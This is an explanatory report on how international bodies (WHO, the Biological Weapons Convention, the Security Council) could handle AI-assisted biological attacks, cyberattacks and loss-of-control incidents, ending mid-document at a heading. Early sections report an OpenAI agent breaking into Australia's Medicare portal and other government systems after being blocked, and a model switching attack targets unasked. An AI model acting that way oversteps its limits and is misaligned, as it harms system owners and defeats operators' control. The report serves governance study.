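# International Bodies Engaged by Biological, Cyber and Loss-of-Control AI Incidents

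## Three kinds of AI incident and what international bodies can do about them

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm, helps someone cause it, or comes close to doing either. Most stay inside one country, where the police, a regulator or a court can deal with them. Others cross borders, as when an attacker in one state uses a chatbot to break into a ministry in another, or a program running in an American data centre gets into a foreign government's servers. Governments then turn to international bodies, whose powers vary greatly with the kind of harm. The World Health Organization (WHO) handles disease outbreaks, and various alliances, treaties and technical networks handle attacks on computers. No established forum exists for AI systems that act outside their developers' control. According to a commentary in IPS Journal, Finland, Norway and more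 than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. Advocates often model such an agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

Compilers of AI incident records disagree about what counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes cases where an AI system caused or nearly caused real-world harm. AIAAIC, another repository, also includes events that only had the potential to cause harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares the definitions and notes that their wording affects what people monitor, report and investigate.

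### The three kinds

In an AI-assisted biological attack, a person uses an AI system to obtain, alter or spread a germ or toxin. Documented cases include plots and suspicious laboratory work. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* reports that the AI company Anthropic found researchers using its Claude model to try to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and to adapt bird flu to mammals. The article also cites the policy institute RAND, which said in 2025 that turning such knowledge into a weapon still takes specialised expertise and laboratory work.

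An AI-assisted cyberattack targets a computer system. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government agencies and compromised about 400 million tax, vehicle, patient and electoral records. The Straits Times reported that the attacker gave the chatbots tasks and left them to work out the steps in between.

The third kind of incident, loss of control, has no attacker. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a program that is given a goal and tools and chooses its own steps) was researching public healthcare spending when it ran into blocks while trying to get the information. It then got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and three other government systems, as Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports.

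How much international attention an incident deserves is a separate question from what kind it is. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of criteria to ten real and structured incidents, with three possible results: "escalate" for cases that need international coordination, "alert" for those that warrant shared information or support, and "discard" for the rest. A state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign was rated "escalate", an autonomous agent pursuing its own strategy "alert", and an alleged terror plot with ricin, a poison from castor beans, "discard". One case of each kind is too few to rank the kinds, and the ricin plot was a near miss. But foreign health and police services would presumably want to hear about a foiled poisoning.

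### Misuse and loss of control

The biological and cyber cases are misuse incidents, in which people use an AI system to cause harm on purpose. In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system acts against its developer's instructions or limits and people cannot reliably direct or stop it. The two kinds differ in where the harmful instruction came from, and in October 2026 the US agencies responsible for technical standards, electronic intelligence and cybersecurity based a definition on that difference. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, uses "control incident" only for significant "uninstructed" actions that break the limits an operator has set. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. The definition therefore excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an outsider hides commands in, for example,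 a web page that an agent reads, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. An agent that breaks into somebody else's network on its own initiative causes both a control incident, because the AI system is the source, and a cybersecurity incident, because a computer system is the target.

The share of the work done by AI is a poor guide to whether an incident is misuse. Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026) describes a 2025 campaign by a Chinese group in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical operations. This was still misuse, because humans selected the targets. Cases are harder to classify when a human intends harm but the model chooses the target. In a session observed by security researchers at Unit 42, a model used by an attacker failed to exploit one weakness, judged the target to be of little value and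 looked for a better one, though no human had asked it to switch.

Some practitioners doubt that pure loss-of-control incidents exist. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that an agent's autonomy always begins with something a human gives it, such as a task, a password or a tool, and that much of what looks like autonomy is the agent filling gaps that people left. He is right about how most such events begin, and this matters for liability, but it does not make them attacks. A company that leaves a gap has been careless, and an investigator who looks for an attacker will waste time and may wrongly accuse a government.

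One possible cause of a loss-of-control incident is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error in a September 2026 brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system that gives wrong answers for lack of knowledge improves as it becomes more competent, but one with a bad objective gets worse because it plans better in pursuit of that objective.

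The threshold for "loss of control" remains unsettled. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, puts it at the point where people can no longer dependably steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The American definition does not require this, so an agent that crossed a line and stopped at once could still have caused a control incident. The strictest usage reserves the phrase for systems that nobody has a clear way to bring back under control. The Australian break-in easily qualifies under the American definition but would be a warning sign at most under the strictest usage. Governments that want a duty to report will have to choose a threshold, and one that only a catastrophe can meet would produce no reports until it was too late.

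### Five tasks

Whatever its kind, an incident that crosses a border gives international bodies up to five things to do:

- Receive notice: someone has to hear of the event, from the state or company where it began or from the victims, early enough to act.
- Send help: experts, equipment, medicine or technical advice for those who are coping with the harm.
- Investigate: gather evidence and establish what happened.
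- Attribute responsibility: establish who answers for the event, as a matter of evidence and as a matter of law.
- Compel a response: make an unwilling state or company stop, pay, change its conduct or admit inspectors.

One body seldom does all five. Several shared the work after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014 with 298 people on board. Ukraine notified the other states concerned under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, which give that task to the state where an aircraft crashes. Interpol, the police organisation, sent a team to help identify the dead. Ukraine handed the technical investigation to the Dutch Safety Board, which reported in October 2015 that a Buk surface-to-air missile had destroyed the aircraft. The Board did not assign blame, because ICAO's rules exclude that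 from safety investigations. Gomez and colleagues cite the same no-blame principle as a model for AI incidents. A criminal inquiry by five countries traced the missile to a Russian army brigade, and in 2018 the Netherlands and Australia formally held Russia responsible. Russia denied responsibility, and an attempt to compel a response failed in the UN Security Council.

The separation helps because people speak more freely to an investigator who cannot prosecute them, and a health agency gets more cooperation if it does not also accuse governments. The drawback is that a case can pass through several bodies and stall at the last one.

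### Treaties, norms and consent

Most of what an international body may do rests on the consent of states. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and many treaties let members leave after giving notice. A norm here means an agreed standard of state behaviour that is not legally binding, though a government that ignores one risks its reputation and perhaps retaliation. Custom is the general practice that states follow because they regard it as law, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty.

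Foreign investigators cannot enter a laboratory or seize a company's server logs unless the host state consents, either case by case or through a treaty it has joined. This requirement is most limiting when an AI system has copied itself onto machines in many countries. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) concludes that no single nation could manage a major incident of this kind without either getting other nations' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. States agree to talks more readily than to access. The United Nations describes its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, launched in September 2025, as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body.

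### When a state answers for harm

The rules on when a state is responsible for an act come mainly from a set of articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of jurists. The General Assembly took note of them in December 2001 without turning them into a treaty, and courts rely on them largely as statements of customary law. A state commits a wrongful act when the conduct counts as its own and breaches an obligation it owed.

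The acts of a ministry, an army or an intelligence service always count as acts of the state, including when such a body uses an AI system to attack another country. Under Article 7, this holds even when an official exceeds their authority or disobeys orders, so a government would struggle to argue that losing control of its own AI agent excuses it.

A private party's act counts as the state's only in narrow circumstances, mainly when the party acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8), or when the state later acknowledged the act and adopted it as its own (Article 11). The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has read the control test strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States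 because effective US control of the operations concerned had not been proved.

Most companies that build frontier AI are private. If a company's agent breaks into a foreign ministry without being told to, the break-in is almost certainly not the home state's act, because no government instructed it. A more promising argument is that the home state is responsible for what it failed to do. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The Court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known of them and gave no warning. Under this standard, which lawyers call due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps against harm it knows of but does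 not have to guarantee the result.

A state can break a duty to prevent an act even if the act is not attributed to it. In its 2007 judgment in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*, the Court did not attribute the genocide at Srebrenica to Serbia, but held that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent it.

Applied to AI, due diligence would depend on whether the home government knew that a company's agents were getting into foreign systems, and what it did about that. The government may well not have known, which is one reason reporting duties matter. Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty online or only a norm. The rules of state responsibility set out the consequences of a breach but do not define what conduct is forbidden. Mondaq's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence And The Law Of State Responsibility*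 calls them "secondary rules" for this reason and warns that many of the underlying obligations for new technologies remain uncertain. A state that lets a company train a risky model breaches no particular obligation before the harm reaches another state's territory, and may not breach one afterwards.

### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council is the main exception to the need for consent, because every UN member has agreed in advance, in Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out its decisions. Under Chapter VII, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may call for provisional measures while it deliberates. It may then order measures short of force (Article 41), such as trade embargoes and cuts to transport and communication links. In practice, it also requires members to freeze the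 assets of named people and companies. If these measures are inadequate, or the Council thinks they would be, it may authorise force (Article 42), but it depends on member states to supply the troops.

The Security Council can find a threat to the peace without an aggressor, as it did in 2014 over the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Its orders also need not target a particular culprit. In 2004, resolution 1540 required all states to adopt laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists and other private groups. Nothing in the Charter would therefore stop the Council from finding that a runaway AI system threatens the peace and ordering a government to have it shut down.

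Any of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive decision, which also needs votes from nine of the fifteen members. On 29 July 2015, eleven members voted for a Chapter VII resolution to set up an international tribunal to try those who had shot down flight MH17, but Russia vetoed it. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council merely recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, could therefore each block any order against themselves or their own companies. Since 2022, a veto has led to a debate in the General Assembly, which can embarrass the state that cast it but cannot overturn the veto.

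The veto does not prevent the Council from meeting, because the decision to meet is procedural. The Council discussed AI in September 2026. IPS Journal reports that many members did not want the Council's work to impinge on other UN agencies that deal with AI.

### Why the kind of incident decides the venue

Those other agencies mostly divide their responsibilities by the means of harm. WHO's rules cover disease, whether it comes from a market, a laboratory accident or an attacker, and the Biological Weapons Convention covers germs and toxins as weapons. Cyber treaties and response teams cover networks and data. This division works tolerably well for misuse incidents, because the AI system adds speed or skill to a kind of harm that existing bodies already handle. An epidemiologist, for example, treats an engineered virus as a virus whether or not AI helped design it.

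Which body handles a loss-of-control incident depends on the damage it happens to cause. If an agent breaks into a server, response teams will treat it as an intrusion. They are good at closing intrusions, but they have no mandate over training and testing, which they would need to examine to learn why an agent with a harmless task broke in. The same failure could also cause other kinds of damage. NIST, NSA and CISA's examples of control incidents, as National Law Review lists them, include unauthorised financial transactions and the manipulation of physical machinery. Three failures with one cause could therefore go to a computer emergency team, a bank supervisor and a factory inspector, none of whom would see the others' files.

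Near misses are handled even less well, because no international body takes up an event that causes no damage. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues for a common record of such events that countries could compare. The UN panel writes in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a reason to keep such a record.

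## Biological attack: the World Health Organization

WHO, the UN's health agency, would probably be the first international body to hear of an AI-assisted biological attack, because the earliest sign is likely to be people falling ill. Its powers come mainly from the International Health Regulations, which are binding rules on how states detect, report and respond to outbreaks that could spread abroad. At the end of 2025 the Regulations had 197 parties, four more than the UN has members.

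### How SARS led to the current rules

WHO's member states adopted the first version of the International Health Regulations in 1951 to replace a collection of older sanitary conventions. The regulations applied only to listed diseases. According to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a release from WHO's regional office for the Americas, the list covered six diseases in 1969 but only cholera, yellow fever and plague by 1981. In 1995 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's members vote, called for a broader text, but negotiators made little progress until the SARS outbreak.

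Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) began spreading in Guangdong, in southern China, in late 2002. Chinese authorities had no duty to tell WHO, because a new kind of pneumonia was not on the list of diseases that countries had to report. WHO picked up rumours and asked about them, and on 11 February 2003 China reported 305 cases and five deaths. Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus on to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. SARS killed 774 of the roughly 8,100 people known to have caught it.

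WHO went beyond its written rules during the SARS outbreak. It relied on unofficial reports, and in April 2003 it advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, although no provision clearly authorised such advice. Member states largely accepted this. In May 2005 the World Health Assembly adopted revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007. They gave both practices a legal basis and extended the duty to report to any event that could become an international health emergency.

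### What a state must report

Annex 2 of the Regulations contains a flow chart, the "decision instrument", which health authorities use to decide whether to notify WHO. They must always report smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype, as the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* explains. For other events they answer four questions:

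- Does the event seriously affect public health?
- Is anything about it unusual or unexpected?
- Does it carry a significant risk of spreading to other countries?
- Is there a significant chance that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. A worksheet from PPHSN (2017), a network of Pacific health authorities, breaks the questions into smaller ones. Its signs of an "unusual or unexpected" event include a suspected intentional or accidental release, failing treatments, and a disease that reappears where it had died out. An engineered germ that made people seriously ill and resisted the usual drugs could therefore meet the test within days, even if nobody yet suspected an attack.

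National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and then 24 hours to notify WHO, according to slides from PAHO (2023). The Norwegian government's *IHR Brief 2* confirms that the 24 hours start only after the assessment. A government can therefore take up to three days after receiving a report to notify WHO. It must then keep sending WHO the information it has on the source of the risk, laboratory results, cases, deaths and control measures.

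Article 7 requires a state to give WHO all relevant public health information if it has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event, "irrespective of origin or source", that may become an international emergency. WHO's *Risk assessment* specifies that this includes natural, accidental and deliberate events. The Regulations also count an occurrence that only creates a potential for disease as an event, so a government might have to report a laboratory leak before anyone fell ill. Article 7 covers information but not samples of the germ.

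### When a government stays silent

WHO can also use news stories, laboratories and other governments as sources. Under Article 9, states should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, about signs of a health risk abroad, such as a sick traveller. WHO must then ask the government of the affected country to verify the report. That government must send WHO an initial reply within 24 hours, with any available public health information.

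WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the government refuses and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states. Before the 2024 amendments, sharing was optional. WHO otherwise keeps a state's notifications largely confidential until, for example, it has confirmed international spread or declared an emergency. Confidentiality makes governments more willing to report early, but neighbouring countries may lose days of preparation.

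### Declaring an emergency

WHO raises the formal alarm by declaring a "public health emergency of international concern", an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General decides whether an event qualifies after consulting the government concerned and then seeking advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. If the government disagrees, the question still goes to the committee after 48 hours.

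The committee advises, but the amended articles, which the Dutch government reprinted in Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatie*, leave the final determination to the Director-General. A government therefore cannot veto a declaration about an outbreak on its own territory, which makes this an unusual power for an international body. In July 2022 Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although most of the committee opposed it. Directors-General declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024, none of them over a deliberate attack.

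A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or isolating patients. The recommendations do not bind states and expire after three months unless renewed.

### The "pandemic emergency" and the states that rejected it

The Assembly added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", in amendments adopted on 1 June 2024. The Director-General can declare one only for a communicable disease that already counts as an international emergency. The disease must have spread widely across several states, exceeded the capacity of their health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing all these things. It must also require rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action. A contagious engineered virus could qualify, but an attack with a toxin such as ricin could not, because poisoning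 does not spread from person to person.

South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental policy organisation of developing countries, explains that amendments to the Regulations bind every party that does not opt out in time. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) set the deadline for objections for 19 July 2025 and entry into force for 19 September 2025. Four states (Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia) had rejected an earlier change that shortened these periods, so their dates were 19 March 2026 and 19 September 2026.

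Eleven parties initially rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them said they needed parliamentary approval first, and Canada has since accepted the amendments. The United States had proposed revising the Regulations with forty other governments and welcomed the result in 2024, according to *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024). It rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, after a change of president, as New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reports. The health secretary and the secretary of state argued that the amendments threatened the country's right to set its own health policy, according to 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International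 Health Regulations*.

The text offers little support for this objection, because the recommendations remain non-binding and Article 3 affirms states' sovereign right to make their own health laws. In practice, a pandemic emergency would have legal standing in most countries but not all.

### When an outbreak looks deliberate

WHO's medical work hardly changes if doctors suspect an attack. Its staff still help to find cases, identify the germ, protect health workers and advise on treatment. But if a notification involves another international organisation's responsibilities, WHO must alert that organisation. For a radiation release this is the IAEA, and for a nerve agent the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), both of which have inspectors. There is no equivalent body for biological weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention created no inspectorate. WHO can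 lend expertise if the UN Secretary-General investigates an alleged attack.

WHO does not name a culprit. The International Health Regulations exclude law enforcement and security measures from their definition of health measures, and WHO has no power to search premises or question suspects. Its staff also need a government's permission to work in a country, and a government that expected an accusation might expel them or stop reporting outbreaks.

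In April 2018, for example, after a suspected chemical attack on Douma, Syria, WHO said that about 500 people had gone to clinics with symptoms consistent with exposure to toxic chemicals, and it demanded access to the area. It did not accuse anyone. OPCW investigators concluded in January 2023 that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack.

WHO's restraint toward governments can turn into flattery. In January 2020 it publicly praised China's openness about the new coronavirus. Leaked recordings later showed that WHO officials were complaining in internal meetings that China was withholding data. The praise may have kept information coming, but it also misled other governments about how much WHO knew.

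### The origin of COVID-19

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 shows how little WHO can do without a government's cooperation. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and from an online disease-alert service. The next day it asked China to verify the outbreak, and it received details on 3 January.

An international team did not reach Wuhan to study the virus's origin until January 2021. Its members worked with Chinese scientists, who had already collected much of the evidence. The team asked for raw data on 174 early patients but did not receive it. The joint report in March 2021 called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". Tedros responded that the possibility needed further investigation, and in July 2021 WHO proposed audits of laboratories in Wuhan, which China refused.

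A later WHO expert group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to a virus that passed from animals to people. It could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory leak, because China had not handed over early genetic sequences or information on the work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories. Earlier that year, in January, the US Central Intelligence Agency had judged, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. In April, a Chinese government paper had suggested that the virus might have come from the United States.

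China had a duty to share information about the outbreak, but the Regulations gave WHO no right to enter a laboratory, seize records or take samples. COVID-19 is an easier case than an attack would be, because the main dispute is whether it came from animals or an accident. A government that had carried out an attack, or was sheltering the attacker, would have more to hide.

### WHO at the end of 2026

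The United States, once WHO's largest donor, has left. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, and Washington says it took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet hostile to WHO. As its income fell, WHO planned to cut almost a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. A state outside WHO can still be a party to the Regulations, but their text does not settle whether a member that leaves WHO automatically remains a party. It is therefore debatable whether the United States, which has the most frontier AI developers, still has a duty to report an outbreak.

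The Assembly also adopted a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. It deals mainly with preparing for pandemics and sharing vaccines, medicines and tests. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of what they produce, at least half of it as a donation, for WHO to distribute. The Agreement relies on the Regulations for declaring the emergency. Unlike an amendment to the Regulations, it will bind only states that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

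States cannot sign the WHO pandemic agreement until they finish an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, which would set out how countries share dangerous germs and their genetic sequences and what they receive in return. They missed the original deadline of May 2026. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators plan three more rounds before the World Health Assembly of May 2027.

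The disagreement is largely about trust between rich and poor countries. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to be able to download pathogen sequences anonymously. Developing countries fear that companies would use their data without any obligation to supply the resulting vaccines. Anonymous access would also make it harder for investigators to learn who had downloaded the sequence of a dangerous pathogen.

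The definition of these pathogens is also unsettled. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes a draft that includes any pathogen with the potential for sustained transmission in humans and for causing a pandemic emergency. That wording would cover engineered pathogens as well as natural ones.

### A worked example

Suppose someone uses an AI model to help design a contagious virus and releases it in two countries. Day 1 is the day the first country's health ministry receives a hospital's report of several patients with severe pneumonia of unknown cause.

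WHO probably knows nothing on day 1. Its staff use software to scan news and social media worldwide, so they may notice a local story, but the ministry has until about day 4 to assess the cases and notify WHO.

By day 7, if both governments follow the rules, WHO has two notifications with case numbers, symptoms and a list of diseases that laboratories have ruled out. It may also have the virus's genome. Chinese scientists published the first coronavirus genome on 11 January 2020, eleven days after WHO heard of the outbreak, and a well-equipped laboratory could be faster. The best early clue to an attack would be patients in two distant places with nearly identical viruses and no travel or contact between them. Odd features in the genome would not prove engineering, because natural evolution can also produce them. WHO might also have convened its Emergency Committee by day 7.

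By day 30 the Director-General would probably have declared an international emergency, as happened 30 days after WHO learned of COVID-19, and perhaps a pandemic emergency too. WHO would know roughly how the virus spreads and which treatments help. Governments or scientists might have told it that they suspected an attack, but it would still describe the origin as under investigation.

WHO might well not know that the attacker had used an AI model. A pathogen's genome does not show whether its designer consulted a chatbot, and none of the four questions in Annex 2 is about how an attacker acquired the skill. The evidence would be on the suspect's devices and in the AI company's records, which would go to the police or an intelligence service. The company has no formal channel to WHO, whose contact in each country is a government office.

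Governments would still have good reason to tell WHO about AI's role. The attacker's conversations with the model could reveal which drugs the attacker had tried to defeat, or whether other versions of the virus exist, and doctors in every affected country would need to know this. Article 7 requires governments to share all relevant public health information, which arguably includes these details. But a government protecting a criminal inquiry or an intelligence source could read that duty more narrowly, and WHO could not overrule it. Unless a government volunteered the information, WHO would most likely learn of AI's role from the press.

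### How WHO performs the five tasks

WHO is best at receiving notice of an outbreak. States are legally required to report by set deadlines and to keep a contact office reachable at all times, and WHO can make its own enquiries when a state does not report. The reporting duty covers the outbreak but not an AI system's part in it. A company that caught a user trying to make a virus more contagious, as Anthropic did with chikungunya, would have no duty under the International Health Regulations to tell anyone.

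WHO can also send help quickly if the affected state asks for it or accepts an offer. It coordinates a network of several hundred institutions that supply epidemiologists, laboratory staff and other specialists, and it keeps a contingency fund for the first days of an emergency. WHO's budget and members' willingness to lend people limit how much help it can send, so the American departure affects this work most.

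WHO can investigate how a disease spreads, with the host government's permission, but not who released it. National police and intelligence services are responsible for identifying the attacker, or investigators outside WHO can do so if governments agree.

WHO cannot compel a response. In early 2020 dozens of governments restricted travel from China against WHO's advice. When a state adopts measures stricter than the recommendations, the Regulations allow WHO to ask for its scientific reasons and to ask it to reconsider. The amendments also created a committee to oversee how states carry out the Regulations, but it must work in a "non-punitive" manner. A state that hides an outbreak risks damage to its reputation and border closures by its neighbours, but any sanctions would have to come from other governments or the Security Council.

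## Biological attack: the Biological Weapons Convention and UN investigations

If doctors suspect that someone released a virus on purpose, WHO still treats it as an outbreak. The accusation falls under the Biological Weapons Convention, a 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, or a separate procedure that lets the UN Secretary-General send investigators to the scene. Neither has a permanent team of inspectors, and governments have argued since the early 1990s about whether to create one.

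### What the Convention bans

The Convention took effect in March 1975 and had 189 parties in April 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques : l'OTAN manque de transparence selon Dmitri Medvedev* (2026). Under Article I, the parties may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the means of delivering them for hostile purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but the same culture becomes illegal once the laboratory intends it for a weapon.

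The treaty's parties have confirmed at several review conferences, held roughly every five years, that the ban covers artificially created or altered agents as well as natural ones. It would therefore cover a virus that an AI model helped to design. The ban also covers germs aimed at animals and plants, which WHO would be unlikely to deal with. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, that efforts to strengthen the treaty should cover threats to agriculture and military equipment as well as those that AI makes possible.

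Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war. In 1996 the parties to the Convention agreed that any use would also breach the Convention, since nobody can use a weapon without first having it. Article IV requires each party to prohibit and prevent banned activities on its territory, but lets it choose the laws for doing so.

### Consultation, complaint and assistance

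A government that suspects a breach can start with Article V, under which the parties promise to consult one another about any problem. It can request a formal meeting open to all parties. In practice these meetings decide by consensus, so the accused state can block any finding against it.

Article VI allows a party to complain to the UN Security Council, with whatever evidence it has. The Council may then open an investigation, with which the parties have promised to cooperate. Article VII requires the parties to help a fellow member if the Council decides that a breach has put that member in danger. A permanent member of the Council can veto either decision.

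The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the Convention, took advantage of this weakness by joining in 1975 while running the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions with the Soviet government the following year but did not complain to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the military cause only in 1992.

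### Cuba's complaint and Russia's

Cuba was the first state to call a formal meeting under Article V. On 21 October 1996 the crew of a Cuban airliner saw an American government crop-spraying aircraft release a mist over Matanzas province. The aircraft was crossing Cuba with permission, on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman. Two months later Cuba found an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, in the same province and accused the United States of dropping the insect. The United States said the pilot had released smoke to make his aircraft easier for the airliner to see.

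The parties met in Geneva in August 1997, ten months after the flight, under a British chairman, Ian Soutar. The Convention had no staff who could have collected evidence sooner. Soutar reported in December that the technical complexity of the case and the time that had passed made a definite conclusion impossible. Most of the governments that sent him opinions saw no link between the flight and the insects.

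In the second case, Russia claimed after invading Ukraine in February 2022 that laboratories there were developing biological weapons with American money. The United States replied that it was paying for public health work and the safe storage of dangerous germs, and the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such programme. Russia called an Article V meeting, which ended in September without agreement. In October it went further and made the first complaint to the Council ever made under Article VI, with a draft resolution that would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate.

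On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted for Russia's draft resolution in the Security Council, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. Most of the Council evidently found Russia's case too weak to justify even an inquiry.

The vote ended the complaint, but Russian accusations continued. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that in April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States of running more than 300 laboratories abroad and using AI there to develop pathogens faster. He offered no documentary proof. Regular inspections could not have proved that no weapons programme existed, but they would have given other governments findings to compare with such claims.

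### Why there are no inspectors

The parties came close to creating an inspectorate in 2001. Since 1995 they had been negotiating a protocol, an addition to the treaty that would bind the states that joined it. That spring the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages. The text would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and admit investigators after a serious accusation. A new international organisation would have run the system.

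On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would do little to catch cheats and would expose American defence research and companies' trade secrets. The other governments decided not to go ahead without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry.

The technical half of the American argument still has supporters. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, explains that the equipment and methods used to make a medicine can also make a weapon, so an inspector cannot easily tell which is intended. Some specialists have concluded that it may be impossible to reliably verify whether a state is keeping its promise. Measuring quantities also helps less than it does with nuclear or chemical weapons. An inspector can weigh uranium and notice that some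 is missing, but a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial and destroy it before an inspection.

Supporters of inspections don't expect them to catch every violation. A visit can show that a supposed vaccine plant has no filling line, or that its staff cannot explain why they need so much fermentation capacity, and the possibility of a visit makes a secret programme harder to hide. The protocol would probably have missed a small programme, but it might have made one as large as the Soviet Union's much harder to conceal.

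Less than two months after the American rejection, somebody began posting letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and senators in the United States. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The attack did not revive the protocol. The parties opened a review conference in November. On its last day, 7 December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating mandate, and the delegates suspended the conference for a year without agreeing on a final text.

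The letters strengthened the case against germ weapons in general but not for this protocol, which negotiators had designed to deter governments. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army defence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. His laboratory had a legitimate reason to hold anthrax, so an international visitor would have found nothing wrong. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. American investigators had seven years and full access to American laboratories, which a foreign team could never expect.

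Without a protocol, the Convention has only an office in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit. The unit opened with three staff and gained a fourth post after 2022, while the OPCW, the equivalent organisation for chemical weapons, has several hundred staff. The unit organises meetings and collects the annual forms on which parties describe their biological research. Usually only about half of the parties submit the forms, and the unit has no authority to check whether they are accurate.

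### The working group of 2022

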